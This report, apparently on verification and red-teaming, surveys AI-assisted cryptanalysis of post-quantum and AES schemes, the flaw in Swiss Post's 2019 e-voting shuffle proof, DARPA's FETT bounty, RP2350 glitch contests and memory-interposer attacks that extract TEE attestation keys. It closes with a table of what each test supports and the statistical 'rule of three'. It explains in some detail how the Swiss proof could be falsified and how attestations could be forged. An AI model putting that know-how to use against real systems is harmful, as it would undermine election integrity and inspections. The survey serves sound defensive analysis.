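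On November 30, Anthropic published a further-reaching result, a quantum algorithm, also found with its models, for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by 21 cryptographers, several of whom had seen the findings two weeks earlier, explains that the advantage is "asymptotic", meaning that if the standards grew larger, their security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than people had believed. At the sizes in use, the new attack is far slower than older ones, which are themselves impractical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

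Neither standard is broken, but CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon and cannot tell whether the improvements will matter in practice. It advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards and to combine designs based on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardize a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient.

### How much survival is worth

The post-quantum competition gives a rough failure rate. Fifteen designs survived the first two rounds and entered the third in July 2020. Within about two years, attackers had broken or badly weakened three of them: Rainbow, SIKE and GeMSS (another signature scheme based on quadratic equations). That is one in five, although with so few designs the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The substantial risk that remained after two rounds of public attack also supports CIRG's advice to combine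 designs. If two designs each had a one-in-five chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, both would fail only one time in 25.

AES has a much better record. It has been the world's most studied cipher for 25 years, and the strongest attacks still work only on weakened versions. Anthropic's model made one such attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

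Few designs get that much attention. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes tests in which language models attacked published schemes. The models found a new way to recover keys from SpoC, a cipher, and an error in the security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme. NIST had dropped both from its competitions years earlier, and few people had a reason to keep studying them.

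Reviewers also examine some parts of a design more closely than others. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argues that people judge ML-KEM by its headline lattice problem and overlook other places to attack it. The proof linking ML-KEM's security to that problem is "non-tight", so it guarantees less at real key sizes than it seems to. Bernstein helped design rival candidates and has an interest in the matter, but Rainbow and SIKE both failed in this way, when attacks exploited features added to underlying problems that remain unbroken.

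A standard's strong reputation can even discourage attackers. Anthropic's model at first produced messages saying that there was nothing easy to find in AES, and it made progress only after a researcher prompted it to look for new ideas. A strong reputation presumably discourages human cryptographers too, and they seldom publish their failures. A competition therefore leaves a good record of successful attacks but almost no record of the effort spent on unsuccessful ones. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* suggests that AI laboratories should disclose what they tried, what withstood attack and how much work went into each attempt, which would make failed attacks much easier to interpret.

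The HAWK attack suggests that years under review are becoming a poor measure of how thoroughly a scheme has been tested. A capable model found the attack in 60 hours, after reviewers who had other work to do had missed it for two years. Checking results may now take longer than finding them. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm by running it, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result.

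Intelligence agencies may also know attacks that they have not published. Britain's GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics did, and kept it secret until 1997. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack on ciphers, more than a decade before academics published it around 1990. There is no public evidence that the agencies are still that far ahead, but such evidence would be secret. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that they saw no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected systems. A host with access to such findings could be well ahead of an inspector who reads only the open literature.

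A product can be insecure even when its design is sound. In *Recovering Rainbow's Secret Key with a First-Order Fault Attack*, Aulbach, Kovats and colleagues (2022) extracted keys by making a small processor skip instructions. The attack did not depend on any flaw in Rainbow's mathematics.

Defenders of open competitions reply that no closed process has a better record. Researchers broke Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK before NIST had standardized them, which is the purpose of a competition. Secret designs have often failed after deployment. The designers of TETRA, a radio system that police forces in many countries use, kept its encryption secret from the 1990s. When Dutch researchers extracted and analyzed it in 2023, they found that one of its ciphers reduced an 80-bit key to 32 bits, short enough for an ordinary computer to try every possible key in minutes. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts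 Institute of Technology told NPR that only attempts to break cryptography with the best available tools can increase trust in it.

The comparison is not quite fair, since a secret cipher that works well attracts no notice. The NSA designed Skipjack in secret and released it in 1998, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full version. But other governments could not examine Skipjack for themselves until its release.

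## The Swiss e-voting intrusion test of 2019

In early 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal service, invited people around the world to attack its new internet voting system. More than 3,000 registered, and none reported a way to change a vote. During the same weeks, three researchers who had not registered read the system's source code. They found that an insider could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the votes were unchanged.

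### What the system claimed

Swiss cantons have run trials of internet voting since 2004. From 2016, four of them used an earlier version of Swiss Post's system, supplied by the Spanish company Scytl, but federal rules allowed at most half the electorate to vote with it. To offer internet voting to everyone, Swiss Post needed "complete verifiability", which combines a check by the voter with a check on the count.

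Each voter receives a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After the vote, the system sends back the codes for the answers it recorded, and the voter compares them with the sheet. If malware on the voter's computer has changed the vote, the codes should not match.

Checking the count is more complicated. Four servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes, encrypt them again and remove part of the original encryption, so that nobody can link a decrypted vote to a voter. A dishonest operator could replace votes during the shuffle, so each server must produce a proof that the votes coming out are the same as those that went in, without revealing who cast them.

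Cryptographers usually want any member of the public to be able to check such proofs, even if everyone running the election is dishonest. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, explains that the Swiss rules required less. Auditors would check the proofs, and the guarantee had to hold only if at least one server-side component was honest. This was still a strong claim, and it is similar to the one made for a treaty protocol, with the host in place of the operator and the inspector in place of the auditors.

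### The official test

The Federal Chancellery, which oversees electronic voting, and the cantons required a public test before anyone used the new system. Swiss Post published the source code on February 7 and opened a copy of the system to attack from February 25 to March 24. It offered up to 50,000 Swiss francs (CHF) for a single report and CHF 150,000 in total. According to iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system*, Swiss Post would pay at least CHF 30,000 for undetected manipulation of votes, CHF 20,000 for manipulation that auditors would notice, and CHF 10,000 for a breach of voters' privacy.

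Participants could attack only Swiss Post's own e-voting infrastructure. The rules excluded attacks on the cantons, the printers of the code sheets, and voters' computers, as well as attempts to overload the system and fake messages meant to trick people into not following procedure. The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* defends these limits by arguing that a public test could not simulate some attacks realistically and that there were better ways to control the risks. That is reasonable for overload attacks, which would have disrupted the test for everyone else. A more important restriction was that flaws in the source code did not count as part of the test, and people had to report them separately.

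To get the code officially, researchers had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication about it with the code's owners. Read literally, this would have let the owners delay publication by continuing to write to the researchers. Critics argued that the conditions violated the federal ordinance, which gives anyone the right to study the code and publish the results. In The Daily Swig's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*, Lewis said that signing would have been unethical because the public had a right to know about critical flaws.

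Bundeskanzlei's *Vote électronique* (2019), the final report on the test, counts 3,186 registered participants from 137 countries. Only 1,090 people or teams logged in, 822 people obtained voting cards, and 80 sent in a total of 173 reports. The organizers accepted 16 reports, all about departures from good security practice, and Swiss Post paid a total of CHF 2,000 for them. Nobody broke into the infrastructure, changed a vote or broke ballot secrecy.

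### A commitment that opens two ways

The three outside researchers were Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Canadian research society Open Privacy, Olivier Pereira of UCLouvain in Belgium, and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne. They downloaded an unofficial copy of the code and asked researchers with official access to confirm that it was authentic. On March 12 the three reported in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) that the proof of the shuffle was unsound.

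The flaw was in a commitment scheme, which lets someone choose a secret number, publish a value that hides it, and later "open" the commitment by revealing the number. The scheme is useful only if nobody can open the same commitment to a different number.

Swiss Post's system used a scheme with public numbers that can be called H and G. To commit to a number *a*, the server picks a random number *r* and publishes

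Hʳ × Gᵃ

Suppose H is 2 and G is 8. To commit to the number 2, the server might pick *r* = 4 and publish 2⁴ × 8², which is 1,024. It can open this commitment by revealing 2 and 4, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But 2¹ × 8³ is also 1,024, so the server could instead reveal 3 and 1 and claim to have committed to 3.

The trick works because 8 is 2³. In general, if G = Hᵉ, a cheater who knows *e* can replace *a* with any other number *b* and compensate by changing *r*:

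r′ = r + e(a − b)

In the real system, the calculation keeps only remainders after division by a 2,048-bit prime, and nobody can feasibly work out *e* from H and G, so the scheme is secure as long as nobody already knows *e*. But each server generated its own public numbers by raising a fixed number to random powers, and anyone who kept those powers could calculate *e*. The auditors could not check whether the operator had erased the powers.

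### From the commitment to a false count

The next step is to use the double opening in the proof. Lewis, Pereira and Teague published a demonstration with four votes, in which the system represents each candidate by a small prime number. The votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 go into the shuffle and 2, 3, 3 and 7 come out, which changes the winner from candidate 2 to candidate 3. The proof still passes verification.

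To check a shuffle, the system derives an unpredictable number *x* and gives the incoming votes the weights x, x², x³ and x⁴. It raises each encrypted vote to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. An honest server gives each outgoing vote the same weight it had before the shuffle, so the two products match. The server commits to these weights and proves that they are the original weights rearranged and that they make the products match.

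A cheating operator can open the commitment one way for the proof about the weights and another way for the proof about the products. The demonstration keeps the votes in their original order for simplicity:

| Vote going in | Its weight | Vote coming out | Weight in the proof of rearrangement | Weight in the proof of matching products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | 2 | x | x + x² |
| 2 | x² | 3 | x² | 0 |
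| 3 | x³ | 3 | x³ | x³ |
| 7 | x⁴ | 7 | x⁴ | x⁴ |

The false weights give the one remaining vote for candidate 2 the combined weight of both original votes for that candidate. The altered vote has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the product and can be for any candidate.

To change votes in this way, the operator of the first server also needs the random numbers that voters' computers used to encrypt the votes. The operator could get these through malware or because a computer's random-number generator was poor, and the system was supposed to resist tampering even if voters' computers were compromised. In another version of the attack, the operator of the last server doesn't need these numbers, but can add votes only for certain candidates and only under some election settings. Otherwise, the operator can still make selected votes invalid.

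Auditors could not have detected either attack by checking the proofs more carefully. The remedy was to derive H and G from public data by a fixed procedure, so that nobody could know *e* and auditors could repeat the calculation. Scytl had a formal proof that the system was secure, but it assumed the shuffle was sound, so the proof could be correct and still not cover the flaw, as with the Wi-Fi handshake.

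A second flaw affected the proof that a server had decrypted votes correctly. The prover in such a proof must answer a challenge it cannot predict. The program calculated the challenge by hashing, or scrambling, some of the data, but left out part of the encrypted vote. Lewis (2019) explains in a set of slides that a cheater could finish the proof first and then choose an encrypted vote to fit. An operator who had the voters' random numbers could use this to turn selected votes into nonsense. The verification would pass, though the invalid votes would probably arouse suspicion at the count.

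The program made the same kind of omission in a proof produced by the voter's computer. Malware could exploit this omission to cast an invalid vote while the voter received the expected codes. The omission also affected the older system, which four cantons were already using.

### Why the registered attackers missed it

The comparison of thousands of attackers with three readers is somewhat unfair to the attackers, since about two-thirds of those who registered never logged in. Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences also found the shuffle flaw independently, so the successful readers numbered at least five. Even so, reading the code was far more productive than attacking the running system, according to the figures in Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019):

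| | Findings about the running system | Findings about the source code |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted by March 29 | 173 | 84 |
| Accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical | 0 | 3 |

The rules explain much of the difference. The largest prize was for manipulating votes undetected, which the shuffle flaw made possible, but participants had to demonstrate it on the running system. They started as outsiders with a voting card, although the proofs were meant to protect voters from people inside the system. To exploit the flaw, participants would have had to break into Swiss Post's infrastructure and take over a server, whereas a dishonest operator would have controlled one from the start.

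Participants' skills probably mattered too. The Chancellery assumed that the participants included interested citizens as well as experts, and the accepted reports concerned ordinary security practice. To find the shuffle flaw, a participant had to know that the proof method by the cryptographers Bayer and Groth is sound only if nobody knows how the public numbers are related. The published figures do not include how many participants read the cryptographic code, so it is impossible to tell how many lacked the skill and how many had no reason to look.

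Lack of time is a weaker explanation. Lewis and her colleagues reported the flaw 33 days after Swiss Post released the code, with 12 days of the test still to run, and they had examined only a small part of the program. Haines and colleagues were told that the program already contained code for generating the numbers properly but never called it, and as far as they knew, no official audit had noticed either.

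The public test may still have helped indirectly. The Chancellery suspected that publicity had drawn more people to the source code, which Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish. Flaws from the Swiss system also turned up in Scytl's software during an election in New South Wales, Australia, where the code was not open to public review.

### The official replies

In *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, Swiss Post accepted that someone could use the shuffle flaw to manipulate votes without detection, but emphasized that the flaw did not let anyone break in and that an attacker would need control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. This fairly describes how hard the attack would be for an outsider, but it does not answer the criticism, because the guarantee was supposed to hold even when all but one of the server-side components were dishonest. Similarly,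 a host who assured an inspector that only the host could rig the detector would be confirming the inspector's concern.

Swiss Post added that the error had been discovered in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) disputed this account.

In *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the Federal Chancellery concluded that the system did not produce conclusive proofs and did not meet the legal requirements. It said "testers" had discovered the flaw during the public test, but in its August report it classed the three serious flaws as outside the test and called the reports about them the most valuable.

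On March 29, after the flaw in the older system was disclosed, Swiss Post withdrew that system from the May 19 vote. The Federal Chancellery (2019) had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws in earlier votes. Swiss Post still announced that around 3,200 experts had attacked the new system and failed to hack the ballot box. Later that year, when it abandoned the older system, Swiss Post (2019) repeated that the new one had withstood more than 3,000 hackers. The claim was true of the running system but misleading about its security, since insiders could have falsified the count.

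### Open code, expert reviews and later tests

The Federal Chancellery commissioned three outside reviews of the older system, according to its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. One came from a Bern group that included Haenni, who had already found the shuffle flaw on his own. Independent experts later examined the new system's organization and cryptography for the federal government. Adamiste (2023), in *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, reports that the security company SCRT found 24 failures to comply with the rules on infrastructure and operation in its first audit and followed them up in a second. SCRT had also run the 2019 test for the authorities.

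Swiss Post now publishes its code and documentation permanently and offers a standing bounty, or reward, for reporting flaws. Researchers can report a flaw publicly and claim the reward afterwards. By 2024 the bounty for undetected manipulation of the electronic ballot was up to CHF 250,000, according to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test*. A separate private bounty program paid €49,450, including €47,500 for the more severe findings, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme*. That is many times what the 2019 test paid, which suggests that people with the right skills do look for flaws when the rules reward them.

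The annual public tests have continued to find mostly minor problems. In 2024, Swiss Post paid CHF 4,500 for one confirmed finding. In 2025, none of the reports concerned the source code, and Swiss Post paid €500 (Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* gives the breakdown). The test of July 6 to 24, 2026, produced 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six of them and paid about CHF 38,000. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) describes the most serious as a threat to the availability of the voting server but not to the votes.

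The 2026 test also let 20 selected testers examine the system in greater detail. It is unclear whether any of them could act as the dishonest operator of a shuffling server, the role needed to exploit the 2019 flaw.

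## Bounties and hacking contests against secure hardware

Most participants in the Swiss test attacked from outside, although the system was supposed to withstand attacks by its own operators. Chipmakers similarly claim that some of their processors protect programs and data from whoever runs the machine. Attackers have tested such hardware in public contests and university laboratories, and the results depended heavily on whether they had physical access to it.

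The protected area of such a processor is a trusted execution environment (TEE), or "secure enclave". Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The processor encrypts the data before sending it to the memory modules, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

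The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The signing key stays inside the chip and the manufacturer certifies it, so a customer can check the statement remotely.

Attestation could help outsiders check how states and companies use AI chips. A host could show that a data center is running the model that outside evaluators examined, without handing over the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting hosted by the research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes this use but lists several obstacles. Current TEEs are typically unsuitable for the largest models. Users also have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how they manage the encryption keys. Against a state that controls the data center, such attestations are "likely to be insufficient on their own". A host that extracted the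 signing key could sign a false statement that the inspector would accept.

### DARPA's bounty for experimental processors

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started a program in 2017 to design processors that stop attackers from exploiting hardware weaknesses through software. From July to October 2020, it paid people to attack the resulting designs in a contest called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). DARPA ran the contest with the Defense Digital Service (a Pentagon technology team) and the security company Synack. Synack's vetted researchers could take part. More than 500 other people registered for a qualifying contest, and 24 passed, according to DARPA (2020).

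Four groups supplied designs. The University of Cambridge and SRI International attached limits to every memory reference, so a faulty program could not reach data outside its own area. The University of Michigan's processor encrypted and reshuffled key pieces of code and data 20 times a second, so anything an attacker learned was out of date within 50 milliseconds. Lockheed Martin added circuits that monitored the main processor for malicious operations. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built enclaves, making its design the closest to a commercial TEE.

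The groups loaded their designs onto programmable chips in Amazon's cloud instead of supplying finished chips, and participants attacked the designs over the internet. DARPA's *FETT BUG BOUNTY* page invited participants to attack "the software layer".

The organizers installed programs with weaknesses that an attacker could have exploited on an unprotected processor. A failed attack was more informative because the testers knew there was something to find, much as with the planted fakes in Field Test 34. Participants could also write their own vulnerable programs to disprove the designers' security claims, and most of the reported flaws were found this way.

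DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours and found ten valid flaws, seven critical and three high-severity. Most of the critical flaws came from interactions between the hardware, its built-in software and the operating system. The designers fixed four flaws during the contest, or three according to DARPA's summary page. DARPA concluded that the bounty had "successfully proved the value" of the designs while showing where they needed more work.

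Participants found ten flaws in 13,000 hours of attack, or one for every 1,300 hours. But the average participant spent only about 22 hours on an unfamiliar kind of processor, so the contest is better evidence of what many people can find quickly than of what a small team could find in a year.

The restriction to software was fair, since DARPA had set out to stop only attacks through software. But it also means that the results apply to a remote intruder. A host with the processor on a workbench could also attack it physically, which no FETT participant could do.

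### A prize for one secret in a one-dollar chip

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of inexpensive computers, allowed this kind of access. In August 2024 it released the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small processor of the kind used in locks and sensors) that costs about a dollar. The chip separates secure programs from ordinary ones, can be set to run only signed software, and has circuits that halt it if they detect a disturbance in its power supply. Attackers use such disturbances, called "glitches", to make a chip skip a step or misread a setting.

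Raspberry Pi ran a contest with the security company Hextree that anyone could enter. It hid a 128-bit secret in the chip's permanent memory and offered $10,000 to the first person to recover it within 30 days. Nobody had succeeded by early September, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to December 31.

Four entrants then succeeded, as Raspberry Pi announced in *Security through transparency*. Hextree, which the company had hired separately to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack.

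| Attacker | Kind of attack | Result | Fixed in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting the power to the permanent memory | Reopened the debugging functions | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Glitching the main power supply | Ran unsigned software | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse on the exposed silicon | Ran unsigned software | Yes |
| IOActive, a security company | Imaging the memory with an ion beam | Read the combined value of each pair of bits | No |
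| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Unlocked protected memory | Yes |

IOActive's attack fell slightly short of the goal because it did not separate the two bits in each pair, but Raspberry Pi still counted it. Although the rules promised a single prize for the best attack, the company paid $20,000 to each of the four winners.

Raspberry Pi also reported that its glitch detectors were less effective, attackers could inject several faults more reliably, and laser attacks were cheaper and simpler than it had thought. Courdesses had built his own laser system on a limited budget. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes the revised chip, which the company released about a year after the original.

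If the contest had ended after 30 days, Raspberry Pi could have truthfully reported that nobody had extracted the secret. The company raised the prize and extended the deadline together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Time was probably important, since Muench described his attack as a "multi-month project" with many dead ends. Few FETT participants can have spent that long.

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 for a practical way to recover an encryption key from signals such as the RP2350 chip's power consumption. When nobody had won after almost six months, the company switched off some of the defenses to test whether the main one would hold without them, and later set the deadline at October 31, 2026 (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*). A public announcement of the outcome is hard to find.

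The secret from the first contest has since been extracted again. Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) reports that Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, used a laser to switch the debugging functions back on and then read the secret. It is unclear whether the laboratory attacked the original chip or the revised one.

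### Cheap equipment on the memory bus

Server processors with commercial TEEs are harder targets than a one-dollar microcontroller, but in 2025 university researchers defeated those too, with equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000. They placed an "interposer", a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or redirect the traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

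| Attack | Equipment cost | TEEs affected | Attestation keys extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Not the main result |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Yes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Yes |

All three attacks took advantage of the way these processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper proposing a defense, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to encryption that is "deterministic". The scrambled value depends only on the key, the location in memory and the data:

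scrambled value = E(key, location, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the same scrambled value appears both times. An observer cannot read the value directly but can recognize it. When the data can take only a few values, the observer can build a dictionary that links each scrambled value to its meaning. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks this way. With enough dictionary entries, the attackers could work out secret keys as the processor used them.

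Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham in Britain, interferes with the memory instead. Its interposer behaves normally while the computer starts up and checks its memory. Then, "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025), it redirects protected addresses to locations that the attacker controls. The interposer, which cost about $50 to build, contains the kind of hidden switch that concerned Tolk. The same group's earlier attack, BadRAM, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but KU Leuven reports that Battering RAM shows the underlying hardware is still exposed.

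WireTap and TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, matter more for verification because they extracted attestation keys. Some of the TEE.fail keys came from fully updated machines that the manufacturers' own checks rated as trustworthy.

TEE.fail also used extracted keys against Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends TEE protection to the graphics processors that run AI models. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could then "run AI workloads without any TEE protections". The customer would still receive a valid attestation. A host could deceive an inspector in the same way, by presenting a valid attestation that an approved program was running in a protected environment while the chips ran something else. The keys came from the main processor, so the attack did not require opening the graphics processor.

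*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates an attack that uses only software, with no interposer, to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. The researchers first ran their own code on the separate security processor inside the chip, then exploited weak access controls on the circuit that stores the secret. Guards and locked doors would not stop this attack, and a host that administers its own servers would be well placed to attempt it.

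### Physical access and the threat model

AMD and Intel did not dispute that the interposer attacks work. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because physical attacks are "out of scope" for SEV-SNP. Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement placing such attacks out of scope. Nvidia also excludes them, according to Wombatech (2025). Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

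Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for cloud customers. They mainly fear intruders on the network, other customers on the same machine, and cloud company employees with an administrator's password. Few of these people can open a server and insert a circuit board. The cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if customers caught it spying on them, so its interests broadly match theirs.

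The argument is already weaker for some commercial users. Some blockchain networks rely on TEEs in machines operated by their members, who may be strangers with a financial reason to cheat. Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer* names three such networks that forged attestations could harm.

This argument fails under a treaty. The host owns the building and employs the guards, and the inspector is there because the host might cheat. A threat model that excludes physical access therefore leaves out the most likely attacker. An inspector who relied on such a TEE would be assuming the host's honesty, which is what the inspection is meant to check.

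The host could buy the same model of processor, extract a key from it in a laboratory elsewhere and use the key to sign false statements, all without opening a server in the inspected building. An inspector could register every chip in the building and accept only signatures from those chips, but the host might have extracted their keys before registration.

Even without a head start, the work would be manageable. Particle.news reports that extracting a key with WireTap takes about 45 minutes. At that rate, one technician would need 750 hours, or about 19 working weeks, for a thousand machines. Newer machines might take longer, but the host could assign more technicians.

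*TEE Anchor* proposes a remedy in which an organization would vouch for particular machines, so that a customer would not have to accept every genuine processor wherever it is. The proposal relies on well-guarded data centers being harder to attack physically. This would help a customer who trusts the organization, but in a treaty the organization running the data center would be the host or a company under its jurisdiction.

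### Enclosures, better memory protection and open designs

The speakers at the AViD workshop were aware of this gap, and some discussed enclosures that would prevent physical attacks or at least record them. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the AI hardware itself. An enclosure, like a seal, can be useful without being impenetrable, as long as secret tampering is difficult and likely to leave a trace.

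Public results of hostile tests on such enclosures are hard to find, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Johnston's team defeated all 244 seal designs it studied. Attackers got around the RP2350's glitch detectors, another form of tamper detection, by switching to lasers and electromagnetic pulses. A server enclosure would pose a further difficulty because technicians have to replace failed parts. It would also have to preserve evidence of past entry, because a host that needed less than an hour to extract a key could remove the interposer long before an inspector looked inside.

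Better memory protection is supported by stronger evidence. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's older Client-SGX, made for personal computers, resisted attacks of this class because its encryption included a value that changed with every write. The same data was therefore encrypted differently each time, which made the attackers' dictionary useless. Client-SGX also checked the integrity of memory, so the processor could detect whether someone had altered the contents or restored an earlier copy. This check addresses the redirection used in Battering RAM.

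Such protection has to be part of the processor, so it cannot be added to chips already installed in data centers. It also does not block every attack. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an attacker could learn secrets without decrypting any data, from the pattern of memory addresses, which travel unencrypted. The 2026 attack on AMD's processors took the secret from inside the chip, where memory encryption makes no difference.

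A third proposal is to publish the designs of security chips so that anyone can inspect them. Tropic Square has published both the hardware design and the built-in software of its TROPIC01 chip, which protects the Trezor Safe 7, a device for storing cryptocurrency. In June 2026, Tropic Square disclosed that Ledger Donjon, which belongs to a competitor of Trezor, had used a laser to make the chip accept unsigned software. According to *Ledger Donjon Discloses Vulnerability in Trezor TROPIC 01 Chip*, the published code had helped the attackers find the routine to disrupt.

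This is a weak argument for secrecy, because secrecy did not protect a comparable product. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes how a single laser pulse let the laboratory reset the password on a cryptocurrency card. The card's chip held an EAL6+ certificate, close to the top of a seven-level international scale for security evaluations. In *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, Stepan Nilov answered for the card's maker that the attack required physical possession, laboratory equipment and expertise, but a host would have all three.

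Two products are too few to show whether open or closed designs are safer. In a treaty, openness also helps because the host and the inspector can both examine the design, so neither has to take the other's word for it. They would still need to check that each chip matched the published design and agree on what to do when someone finds a flaw. All production versions of TROPIC01 have the weakness that Ledger Donjon found, and Crypto India Magazine's *Trezor and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet* (2026) reports that the maker cannot repair chips already in use. Inspectors who depended on such a chip would have to replace every unit, and they would need the host's consent to do it.

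## What a red team's scope and budget allow one to conclude

The attackers in these cases had very different access and resources, so two results that look alike can mean different things. The last column of the table gives the strongest claim each result supports. The entries in the effort column are rough because published accounts often give only the length of the exercise.

| Case and attacker | Access | Effort | Out of scope | Result | Strongest claim supported |
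|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field Test 34, 1967: plant employees | Controlled the plants and the fakes | 32 fakes of four types | Better fakes, sham plants | Inspectors caught 3% of fakes at the lowest access level and 62% at the highest | More access helped inspectors catch these four types |
| Seals: a small laboratory team | Samples to practice on | Median of 43 seconds at the container | Blind inspections, in most cases | The team defeated all 244 designs | None of these designs stops a practiced attacker if inspectors follow the usual procedure |
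| British–Norwegian visit, 2009: no attacker | Host owned the site and supplied the instruments | Several days | Deliberate cheating | Four green lights for the declared object | An honest, helpful host can complete the procedure |
| American warhead detector, 2000: no attacker on the inspector's behalf | Designers controlled everything | One demonstration | Planted switches, fake cores | The detector confirmed a real core's declared properties | The detector can recognize a real core when nobody interferes |
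| Muffled nuclear tests: American and Soviet testers | Their own test sites | Two nuclear explosions in cavities | Digging a large cavity in secret | Signals about 70 times weaker at 0.38 kilotons, 12 to 15 times at 8 to 10 | A salt cavity can muffle a small explosion about 70-fold |
| Test-ban inspections, 2008 and 2014: role-played hosts | Controlled the search area | 23 and 30 days | Deceptions of the hosts' own devising | Inspectors found good evidence only where the script had an explosion | Inspectors can find some planted evidence in the field |
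| Post-quantum competition: cryptographers worldwide | Complete designs | Years, unevenly spread | Faults in finished products | Attackers broke or badly weakened 3 of 15 third-round designs | The survivors resist the attacks published so far |
| Swiss voting test, 2019: 1,090 people or teams who logged in | The running system, from outside | Four weeks | Source-code flaws, voters' computers | Nobody changed a vote | These outsiders found no way to change votes in four weeks |
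| DARPA contest, 2020: over 580 researchers | Remote, through software | 13,000 hours | Physical attacks | Ten serious flaws | Remote attackers who spend about 22 hours each seldom find a serious flaw |
| RP2350 contest, 2024: anyone | The chip itself | Up to five months | Everything except one stored secret | Four winning attacks | Someone holding the chip can extract the secret |
| Server processors, 2025: university researchers | The machines and their memory slots | $50 to $1,000 of equipment | No client set limits | Researchers extracted attestation keys | A host can forge attestations from the affected processors |

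The value of a failed attack depends on how likely the team was to succeed, which can be estimated at least roughly.

### The arithmetic of failed attacks

Statisticians have a simple rule for events that have not yet happened. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of *n* trials fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

p = 3 / n

After *n* attempts without a success, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon whose first 30 patients have had no complications can claim only that the complication rate is probably below 10%.

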